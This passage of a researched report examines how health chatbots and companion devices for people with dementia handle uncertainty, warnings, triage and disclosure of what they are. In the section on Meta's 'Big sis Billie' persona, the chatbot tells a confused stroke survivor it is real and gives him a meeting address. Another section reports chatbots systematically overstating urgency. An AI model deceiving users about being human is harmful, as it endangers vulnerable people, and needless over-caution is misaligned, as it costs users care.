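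Newer models differ considerably in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. These were not health questions, so the results show that good calibration is possible, but not that a health chatbot has it. Developers can train for calibration by rewarding confidence that matches accuracy, though an accurate confidence estimate helps only if the user responds to it sensibly.

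### Sampling several answers

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and see how often the answers agree. In one version, semantic entropy, the system generates, say, ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree, 1 if they split evenly between two diagnoses, and higher if they are spread more widely.

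In Testoni and Calixto's comparison, semantic entropy was the best method overall and worked even with small models. However, it requires the model to answer ten times, which costs more and can slow down a spoken reply. They got close to its performance from a single answer by counting signs of hesitation in the model's written reasoning, such as the word "Wait" and self-directed questions, but they tried this on only two models.

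A model's repeated answers can also agree because its training text favored one answer. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" nearly every time, which looks like confidence. In their tests, agreement was the best way to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones on exam cases, but asking the model to rate its confidence as a number worked better on both sets of patient conversations. People talk to a home device in conversation, so the method that works best on exam cases may be the wrong choice for it.

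### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while the model processes a question. Developers record these numbers for many answers they know to be right or wrong, then train the probe to tell the two apart. The probe can then estimate in a single pass how likely a new answer is to be right.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small open models using textbook-style medical questions. They then had another model rewrite the questions as clinical notes, internet slang and the plain language of patients. The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, and the patients' wording caused the smallest drop in three of the four models. The probes outperformed token-based uncertainty and repeated sampling by 0.06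 to 0.11, but only matched the much simpler method of asking the model whether its answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "yes".

The probes were less reliable on questions from other exams, where AUROC fell by 0.12 on one set and 0.21 on another. Their raw scores were also badly calibrated, so a developer would have to rescale them before reading them as percentages. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't use a probe because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

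### What the user adds to the uncertainty

If a woman says she takes fifteen milligrams and the device transcribes it as fifty, the model may give a correct, well-calibrated answer about the wrong dose. Speech recognition software normally passes on only one transcript, so nothing in the language model's input shows that another number was possible. If a person with dementia pauses to find a word, the device may also stop recording and miss the rest of the sentence.

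In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name both problems as known risks for people with cognitive impairment. They tried their voice assistant for calendars, reminders and to-do lists with four women with mild to moderate dementia. The assistant sets no strict time limit on replies and asks a follow-up question when a request is unclear. They observed no recognition errors in the pilot, but four people doing set tasks can't show how often such errors happen at home. A device can at least repeat a number back before using it, though someone who isn't sure of her dose may agree to the wrong one.

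AI-Care answers questions about medicines and allergies from records that a carer has checked, rather than from the user's memory, because the user may misremember a dose. Neither the user nor the assistant can change these records in conversation. The records may still be out of date, but a carer can correct them.

Omitted symptoms are harder to handle because the system has to detect what the patient hasn't mentioned. Ren and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as models received more of the patient's information. Their method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the suspected illness and checks which ones the patient has reported, contradicted or not mentioned. Missing symptoms lower the confidence score, which gives the system a reason to ask about them. With Llama-3.1 on simulated conversations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 above the average of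 the 27 other methods. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) instead uses a probe that flags an ambiguous question before the model answers it.

A model that is otherwise cautious can be overconfident when it receives contradictory information. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions while stating only 75% to 85% confidence. The exception was a case of moderate Alzheimer-type impairment with conflicting signs of dementia and depression. The model was right in only four of nine trials of that case, but its confidence averaged 72.8%. Nine trials are very few, but the result is relevant because people with memory loss may give a chatbot contradictory accounts.

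Users can also talk a model out of a right answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models on medical exam cases in which the patient pressed a mistaken belief for three turns. Claude Sonnet 5 started with the highest accuracy (60.3%) and stayed ahead, but it lost about as much accuracy as some much smaller models. A person with anosognosia, who insists that nothing is wrong, could put the same pressure on a model without meaning to.

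### How much accuracy people lose

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is the best measurement of what happens when ordinary people consult LLMs themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario and used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

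| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group, who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out details. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Even when the chatbot named a relevant condition, many users didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered.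 Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants came from the general adult population, so the trial doesn't measure how people with cognitive impairment would do. The gap could well be wider for people with dementia, because they have to recall their symptoms from memory, while the participants had the scenario written out in front of them.

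### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

The 51.6% failure rate that AARP cites for ChatGPT Health comes from a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* gives its title as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. They tested the system on 60 clinical vignettes in 16 versions each, for a total of 960 responses. They instructed it to choose one of four levels of urgency and not to ask questions.

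The percentage is based on far fewer than 960 responses. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emergency department was the single correct answer for only four vignettes in the released data. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each vignette had 16 versions, giving 64 responses. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level in 33 of them, including 28 for the asthma vignettes.

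Another result may matter more for cognitively vulnerable users. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advice shifted towards less urgent care when vignettes minimised the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). People who are unaware of their own illness often play it down, and a relative who has grown used to the illness may do the same.

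Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, since ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. The models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time with the original instructions. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21%. So the 51.6% is not a stable failure rate for AI triage.

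Most of the free-text "failures" were advice to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms got worse. Scorers had to put this in the 24-to-48-hour category. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor who reviewed 23 difficult examples considered 20 safe.

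That is reassuring for a patient who can follow a conditional plan. Someone with dementia may have to find the glucose meter, read it correctly, remember the threshold and act on the result. The instruction "go to hospital if it's above 250" could fail for this person even if "go to hospital now" would work. Neither study tested this, and without information about the person's impairment, a chatbot has no basis for choosing the simpler instruction.

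### Two kinds of doubt about one pill

When the woman asks whether she has taken her heart pill, the kitchen device could be wrong about the drug, such as how many pills she should take each day, or about whether she took one this morning. A medication record that her daughter or pharmacist has checked removes most of the doubt about the drug, but none of the doubt about whether she took it.

Suppose she takes her pill on 80 of 100 mornings. On 10 of the other 20, somebody opens the box but she doesn't swallow the pill. The device then records an opening on 90 mornings, and she has swallowed the pill on 80 of them, or 89%. If the device answers "Yes, you took it" after every opening, it is wrong one time in nine.

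Now suppose the medication record is right 99% of the time and the two kinds of error are independent. The device is then right about both the drug and the swallowing about 88% of the time (0.99 × 0.89). Perfect knowledge of the drug would raise that only to 89%, while a sensor that was 99% reliable about swallowing would raise it to 98%. The device may also be right less often on the mornings when she asks, since a phone call that interrupts her routine could make her both miss the pill and wonder whether she took it.

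None of the confidence methods is likely to detect that someone opened her pill box but didn't take the pill. If a developer asks a language model ten times whether a woman who opened the box took her pill, it may answer yes every time. The uncertainty comes from the sensor, which records only that the box was opened, so the designer has to measure it separately. For example, a relative could count the remaining pills each week and compare the count with the recorded openings. Even an accurate count would miss a pill forgotten on the table, because that pill has left the box too.

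## Putting uncertainty into words

Suppose the designer of the kitchen device has established that the woman swallows her pill on 89% of the mornings when the box opens. The device still has to express that figure in a form she can use while standing at the counter. It can do this in five basic ways.

| Form | What the device could say | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I'm an AI system and I can make mistakes." | Whether this answer is one of the mistakes |
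| Hedge | "I think you took it." | How sure "I think" is |
| Number | "There's an 89% chance that you took it." | Whether 89% is high enough |
| Specific reason for doubt | "Your pill box opened at 8:05, but I can't tell whether you took the pill." | What to do about it |
| Referral | "Please ring your pharmacist." | Why, and whether it can wait |

A disclaimer is a statement that the system is not a professional or may be wrong, and it stays the same whatever the question. A hedge weakens one particular answer. A referral is advice to contact a particular person or service. Designers can combine these forms, but adding more doesn't necessarily leave the user with less to work out.

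### Fewer disclaimers, plenty of referrals

Two counts of warnings in chatbots' health answers seem to contradict each other. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 medical questions that people search for online, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. But Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the answers advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

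The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded phrases such as "consult your physician". Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on the same five-point scale and scored each answer by the strongest advice in it, so an answer with both counted as a referral. The results for Grok 3, which was in both studies, suggest that a model can omit such disclaimers and still refer most patients to a professional. It gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second told the patient to see a professional, some of them urgently.

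The questions also differed. The 227 in the German study came from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person, so a referral was nearly always reasonable. The other set included questions about test results and medicines. Medicine questions, like the woman's about her heart pill, drew the fewest disclaimers of any category, 2.5% across all years. The 2022 figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medicines.

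Both counts are old for this field. The closest thing to a newer figure comes from the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which included chatbots from as recently as March 2026. The researchers did not count disclaimers, but the chatbots still readily recommended professional care, often more urgently than the case required.

It is unclear how much users lose when disclaimers disappear. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had minimal effect on what people thought or did, and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting it is probably what makes it useful, since users can't learn anything about a particular answer from a disclaimer that is identical in all of them.

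Referrals have the same weakness if they never vary. In the German study, GPT-4o recommended seeing a professional in most of its answers to low-urgency questions, although the raters thought online advice would be enough at first. The urgency of the referral was more informative, since only 4% to 10% of each model's urgent referrals went to low-urgency cases. But GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals for a set that included 40 high-urgency questions, so many people with potentially serious symptoms got the same ordinary advice as everyone else.

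A referral can also be unhelpful. Joe Riley, the man in the senators' letters who delayed his cancer treatment, already had doctors who had told him what to do, so "Please consult a professional" would have added little. He might have benefited more from a specific statement that his doctors had examined him, that the chatbot hadn't, and that waiting carried its own risk.

### Selective reliance

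A warning can easily make people trust a system less, but that helps only if they get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Selective reliance measures this as the share of correct answers people follow minus the share of incorrect answers they follow. Someone who follows every correct answer and no incorrect ones scores 100 points, while someone who follows every answer or none scores 0.

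None of the experiments on wording described from here on set out to test people with cognitive impairment. The one that shows selective reliance most clearly tested working health professionals. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. All were women, with an average age of about 41 and nearly 15 years in the job. Each read four answers from a chatbot, some correct and some not, and said whether she would follow the advice. In routine scenarios with a clear official answer, such as when to give a newborn the tuberculosis vaccine, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones:

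selective reliance = 84.7 − 58.7 = 26.0 points

In ambiguous scenarios, such as a family resisting a hospital birth, the figure was 23.8 points. So even experienced workers accepted more than half of the wrong advice on subjects they were trained in.

Wadhwa and colleagues also varied who the chatbot seemed to speak for, while keeping the medical content the same. One version was a neutral robot, another reported what most local health workers do, a third told a story about a named colleague, and a fourth cited the health department's guidelines.

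| Persona | Followed correct answers (clear scenarios) | Followed incorrect answers (clear scenarios) | Selective reliance (clear scenarios) | Selective reliance (ambiguous scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 32.4 |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | −8.6 |
| A named colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | −6.2 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 81.8 |

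The workers liked the colleague's stories best, choosing them in 53 of 61 side-by-side comparisons, against 11 of 61 for the health department's. But they also followed 90% of the colleague's wrong answers in the clear scenarios and all of them in the ambiguous ones. The numbers in each cell are small (the 9.1%, for example, is one wrong answer followed out of 11), but the gap between the two personas is too wide to be explained by chance alone. It should worry anyone designing a companion device, because such products aim to be warm and familiar.

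Workers said the official tone made them check the advice against what they knew, but this doesn't mean a care robot should sound like a government circular. One worker said of a wrong answer, "I slowed down and compared." That works for someone with years of training to draw on. The woman in the kitchen is asking because she has no memory of the pill to check the answer against, and an official voice might make her more obedient.

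### Why hedging everything fails

If a device says "I may be wrong" after every answer, the phrase doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. A user who takes it seriously can only follow fewer answers of both kinds. Suppose a blanket warning made the Indian health workers ignore a random quarter of the advice they would otherwise have followed. They would then follow 63.5% of the correct answers and 44.0% of the incorrect ones. They would be more sceptical, but their selective reliance, the gap between those two rates, would fall from 26.0 points to 19.5.

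A hedge does help when it marks the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out and places it. The 210 participants, UK adults with an average age of 37.5 and no self-reported cognitive impairment, read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. One group could see the board, and the table covers the four that could not. The AI system had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

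| The AI system's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, often vague | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

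People could not tell right moves from wrong ones from the original messages alone. When the messages described each move exactly and hedged on about half of the wrong ones, acceptance of wrong moves fell by more than half. But the researchers could place those hedges only because they knew the right answers. A real product would have to use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves. Hedges based on that estimate did clearly worse than the well-placed ones and no better than exact descriptions alone. When such a hedge fell on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

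Hedging only some answers may also lead users to assume that the rest are safe. In the puzzle study, when hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge. They accepted 56% of the same moves when no moves were hedged. The difference could be due to chance, but designers should check for this effect.

The exact description is the most useful result for the kitchen device. When the AI system said precisely what it had done, people noticed many of the mismatches themselves, so the system did not need to detect its own errors. "Your pill box opened at 8:05" similarly reports what the sensor recorded without guessing that she took the pill. However, the puzzle participants had their own instruction in front of them to compare with the description, and she may have nothing similar.

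### What longer warnings do

The best evidence on older people comes from China. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 adults aged 60 and over, with an average age of about 67.5, through community centres, clinic waiting rooms and WeChat groups. Each participant saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. A randomly chosen half saw the answers with source labels and a short panel that warned the information might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advised them to check it.

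| Outcome | Plain answers | Answers with safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check the information (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Comprehension (0 to 8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Opened an optional panel about sources | 27% | 42% |

People who saw the cues were somewhat more inclined to check the answers and found them slightly less trustworthy, but their intention to rely on them did not clearly change. The difference in opening the source panel was not statistically significant after adjustment, and opening the panel is a much weaker form of checking than calling a doctor. The panel also included an instruction to check the information, shortly before the questionnaire item on whether people would do so, which may account for some of the effect.

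The cues did not make the answers harder to understand, which matters for a population that often struggles with crowded screens. But 25% of the people shown source labels didn't report noticing a source prompt, and 15% of those without labels said they had seen one. Yu and colleagues report no cognitive screening and excluded anyone who could not give informed consent, so the results describe older adults in general. About a third of participants had help from a relative or an interviewer. The chatbot's answers also contained no errors, so the experiment could not measure selective reliance, and lower trust in accurate answers is not in itself an improvement.

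A much longer warning had a larger effect on trust but did not make people surer of when to use the system. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 500 US adults, only 24 of whom were 65 or older. A comparison group saw the standard line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The others first read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with it. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models work made no clear difference.

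The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, but confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, many participants resolved to be careful, with one writing that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", but few said what they would verify or how. Some misread the examples. One person thought a card about privacy showed an AI system retrieving a real patient's medical records.

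Responses to the cards also varied around the average. People who knew more about how language models work became more confident after reading them, while those who least like effortful thinking became less confident. Disliking effortful thinking is not equivalent to having dementia, but readers had to take in several abstract risks and later apply them to a particular question, and memory loss would interfere with both. The cards also had no detectable effect on the preference for AI over web search as a source of emotional companionship, so a companion device may need a different kind of warning. Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes, and participants did not have to decide whether to follow an answer.

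### Words and numbers

Small changes in phrasing can have large effects, which can make it hard for designers to choose the right hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
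| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the small gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, which few writers would expect. "I'm not sure" was also the chat models' most common expression of doubt, and people nearly always ignored what came after it. If the kitchen device opens with that phrase, the woman may ignore the useful part of the answer too.

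Everyday frequency words can also be misread. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one that may affect up to 1 in 10 people. Somebody who doesn't know the scale could easily think that most people get the side effect, and might stop taking the medicine. A device that reads the leaflet aloud should give the figure along with the word.

Numbers avoid this vagueness, but people don't take them at face value either. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked 150 US online workers how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing various forecasts of rain, and ran a similar experiment on approving loans. Making the probabilities accurate was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them. The researchers then applied a correction from prospect theory, a theory of how people perceive risks, which holds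 that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If p is the stated probability, the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ controls the amount of distortion. With the value that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, 0.71, a stated 89% feels like about 78%. The correction works backwards from this and reports a more extreme number, so that the perceived probability comes out right. Decisions followed the corrected forecasts significantly more closely, though people said that they trusted all the versions about equally.

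This correction would be hard to defend for medicines. To make an 89% chance feel like 89%, the kitchen device would have to announce about 97%, a false number that would mislead anyone who took it literally, such as a nurse or the woman's daughter.

Even a number that she understood perfectly wouldn't tell her what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that she has already taken the pill, D the harm of a double dose and M the harm of a missed one. Waiting is safer than taking another pill if

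p × D > (1 − p) × M

If there is an 89% chance that she has already taken the dose, waiting is safer unless a missed dose would do more than about eight times as much harm as a double one (0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.1). Few people, with or without dementia, could work that out on the spot. A pharmacist can do it in advance for each medicine, so that the device can give her only the conclusion.

### What excessive caution costs

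A designer afraid of missing something serious may decide the device should always recommend urgent help. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested on invented psychiatric cases already lean that way. Of their 786 wrong urgency ratings, 763 were too urgent. They overstated the urgency in 53.8% of routine cases and in 80.4% of those that needed an assessment within a week. The bias remained when the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a multiple-choice answer, with 39.6% of recommendations too urgent and 1.4% not urgent enough.

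Some of this caution prevents harm, but at least part of the excess seems avoidable. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more, and most people would accept several unnecessary appointments to avoid one missed emergency. But the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well and tended to set the threshold for each level too low. Correcting each chatbot's ratings with a fixed rule improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies. The rule also worked on newly worded messages about the same cases, though nobody has shown that it works on new cases.

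The study involved no users, so it did not measure how the caution might harm them. For someone with dementia, the harm could be serious. An unnecessary trip to an emergency department means hours of noise, strangers and unfamiliar rooms, and perhaps a relative leaving work to come along. After a few false alarms, the relative may tell the person to ignore the device, and either of them may then ignore a real warning. A healthy adult can often recognise overcautious advice and wait until morning, but a person with impaired judgment is less able to do so.

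### Three answers to the pill question

Of three possible answers to "Have I taken my heart pill today?", the worst is the one that sounds most like a normal chatbot: "You probably took it this morning. I'm an AI system and can make mistakes, so please consult a healthcare professional if you have any concerns." This answer treats opening the pillbox as taking the pill. The disclaimer doesn't mention the sensor, which is the actual source of the doubt. It also tells the user to consult a professional only if she has concerns, after giving her a reason not to be concerned.

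A better answer is "I'm not sure whether you took your pill. There's an 89% chance that you did. Please check with your doctor." This is honest about the uncertainty, but it gives her a number she can't act on. It also leaves out the one fact the device has, the time the box opened, and any advice on what to do with the pill while she waits for the surgery to ring back.

The best answer states what the device has detected, what it can't detect and one safe thing to do: "Your pill box opened at 8:05. I can't tell whether you took the pill. Please don't take another one yet. I'm ringing your pharmacist." The sentences are short, and the user only has to wait, without judging a probability or deciding whom to call. The first sentence doesn't say "Someone opened your pill box" because that could frighten a woman who lives alone and is prone to suspicion.

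The evidence for this answer is indirect. The puzzle experiment supports using exact descriptions instead of vague messages, and the consent research supports short statements at the moment of need, but nobody in the wording experiments had to act on an answer like this one. The advice to wait has to come from a pharmacist or doctor who knows her medicines, because for some drugs a missed dose is the greater danger. The designer should store that advice with her medication record, along with another number to ring when the pharmacy is closed.

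## Saying what the system is and what it cannot do

The kitchen device's answer about the pill works only if the woman knows that a device with one sensor is talking to her. Some users don't know they are talking to a machine. Thongbue Wongbandue, a stroke survivor, believed a chatbot was a real woman and died in March 2025 after setting out to meet it. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript.

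Bue, as his friends called him, was a retired chef in New Jersey. His family said he never regained the focus to cook, even at home, after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so safeguards that depended on a diagnosis would not have protected him.

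The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created for its messaging services. Bue's first message to it was the letter T. The conversation soon turned romantic, although he told the chatbot he had had a stroke and was confused. When it proposed a meeting, he asked repeatedly whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied, and it gave him an address in New York and a door code.

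The interface did disclose that Billie was an AI system. Text at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. The profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, so a user who didn't know what "AI" meant could reasonably take Billie for a verified person. The term wasn't obvious to Linda either. She answered "It's a what?" when their daughter, Julie, later looked at the messages and told her Billie was an AI.

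However, Bue's questions suggest that a clearer label would not have been enough. He suspected something was wrong and gave the chatbot several chances to correct him. A label is weak evidence against a direct reply, because the reply is more recent and answers the user's question. Julie thinks her father would probably have stopped believing someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

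His family tried to stop him. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in New York, distracted him with an errand and hid his phone. Their son called the police, who could only persuade Bue to carry a tracking device. He left for the station that evening, fell near a car park and died three days later. Linda had thought a robber was luring him to the city. The family found the chat only after his fall, too late to tell him that Billie was a chatbot.

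Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real. Its internal rules ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict such claims or invitations to meet in person. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Bue's death, its chatbots were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real people. Senator Bennet's office reports that senators asked Meta to make its disclosures more visible, but a more visible label wouldn't stop a chatbot from contradicting it.

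A contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosures make companion chatbots much safer, since most users probably know that the chatbots aren't human and use them anyway. This is a reasonable objection to relying on notices for the general public, but the contributor also accepts that some users will misunderstand what they are talking to. Those users most need a true answer to "Are you real?"

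### Who operates it, whether it cares and whether it is alive

*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) describes three misunderstandings that a companion device can create in people with cognitive impairment. Users may not know who or what operates the device, may believe its feelings are real, or may think it is a living animal.

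One example is a commercial tablet that shows a talking cartoon dog or cat. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watch and listen through the tablet and type what the pet says, so even the disclosure "I'm an AI system" would be misleading. A user who thinks she is alone with a cartoon may undress or discuss her bank account in front of a stranger. After she puts the pet to sleep, the tablet may still occasionally switch on its sensors to check on her.

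The company's disclosures were hard to interpret. The pet introduced itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and the words "audio video streaming for monitoring" appeared on a sticker. The developer said the vagueness was slightly deliberate and left carers some choice about how to explain the device. One care provider said her organisation simplified its explanation of the technology because most clients wouldn't understand it. She also asked whether it mattered to a cognitively impaired person if a human or a computer was replying. It matters at least for privacy, whatever the user feels about the companionship.

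Staff can explain clearly to cognitively vulnerable users what a system is. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Telenoid, a remotely operated robot, with five people with severe dementia. Staff showed them a picture of the robot beforehand and explained that somebody would speak through it. They repeated the explanation just before the session, with the robot in front of the participants.

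The tablet's messages also included "I love you". One user, a widower who had worked in technology, told his daughter that the dog on his tablet "thinks I'm real good!" A technician may have been fond of him, but he reportedly didn't know a technician was involved. Portacolone and colleagues recommend that devices for this group look like robots instead of pets and not simulate affection. Their case study draws on a public seminar, interviews with two care providers and media reports. They did not measure what users believed, and they ask how anyone can be certain that users think the pet is real.

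A review by Wang and colleagues offers more direct evidence on that question. It covers 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia interacted with robots. Some participants asked about feeding a robot cat or letting it out, and one thought its hard body meant it was injured. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying robot baby, apparently to check its nappy. Some participants became distressed when they couldn't give a meowing robot cat what they thought it was asking for.

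Treating a robot as alive doesn't prove that someone believes it is. One person with dementia said of a robot cat, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" Another told PARO, the robot seal, that he loved it and also pointed out where its batteries were. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowing play from a false belief that the person never questions. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and most of the studies relied on what researchers and carers observed.

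People's beliefs about what a robot is can also change from day to day. In a Swedish study, carers introduced JustoCat, a robot cat, to four people with severe dementia as a robot and not a live animal. One participant still took it for a real cat on some days, influenced by its purring and breathing, but recognised it as a robot on others. The carers may have added to the confusion by asking questions such as "Is it breathing?" In a hospital study, a staff member told a man called Max that PARO was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Staff also told him that it seemed to like him, and he came to think so too.

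These contradictions are much gentler than Billie's, but here too an accurate introduction was followed by conversation that suggested otherwise. We can't tell how common they are, because only seven of the 26 studies described how anyone introduced the robot. None reported a debriefing at the end, when researchers could have explained again what the robot was.

### How a friendly design exaggerates a machine's abilities

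*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) discusses "dishonest anthropomorphism", a mismatch between what a robot can do and what its human-like features lead people to assume. A designer can create this mismatch without writing anything false. Eyes suggest that the robot can see, and a name and consistent personality suggest that it will remember its owner. A warm voice asking "How are you feeling?" suggests that someone will act on the answer.

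The robots in the dementia studies have many lifelike features. Researchers programmed one to sway slightly while silent so that it seemed to breathe, and another to mention feeling hungry. Users interpret these details with some care. In a group of people with moderate dementia, two discussed whether a robot was blinking or winking at them, and what it expected in return.

Human-like features can also mislead users about what a device can do. This may be more dangerous than thinking the device is alive, because a person may rely on help that isn't coming. The wording in the table is an example and would have to match the particular product.

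| What the user may believe | Why she may believe it | What the device could say |
|---|---|---|
| It will see me if I fall | It has a camera and turns towards her | "I can't see you outside this room. Wear your alarm button." |
| It will call an ambulance | It makes video calls and asks about her health | "I can't call an ambulance. Press your alarm button." |
| It remembers yesterday | It uses her name and knows her favourite songs | "I have no record of what we said yesterday." |
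| It keeps my secrets | It behaves like a friend or grandchild | "I send information about your day to your daughter." |

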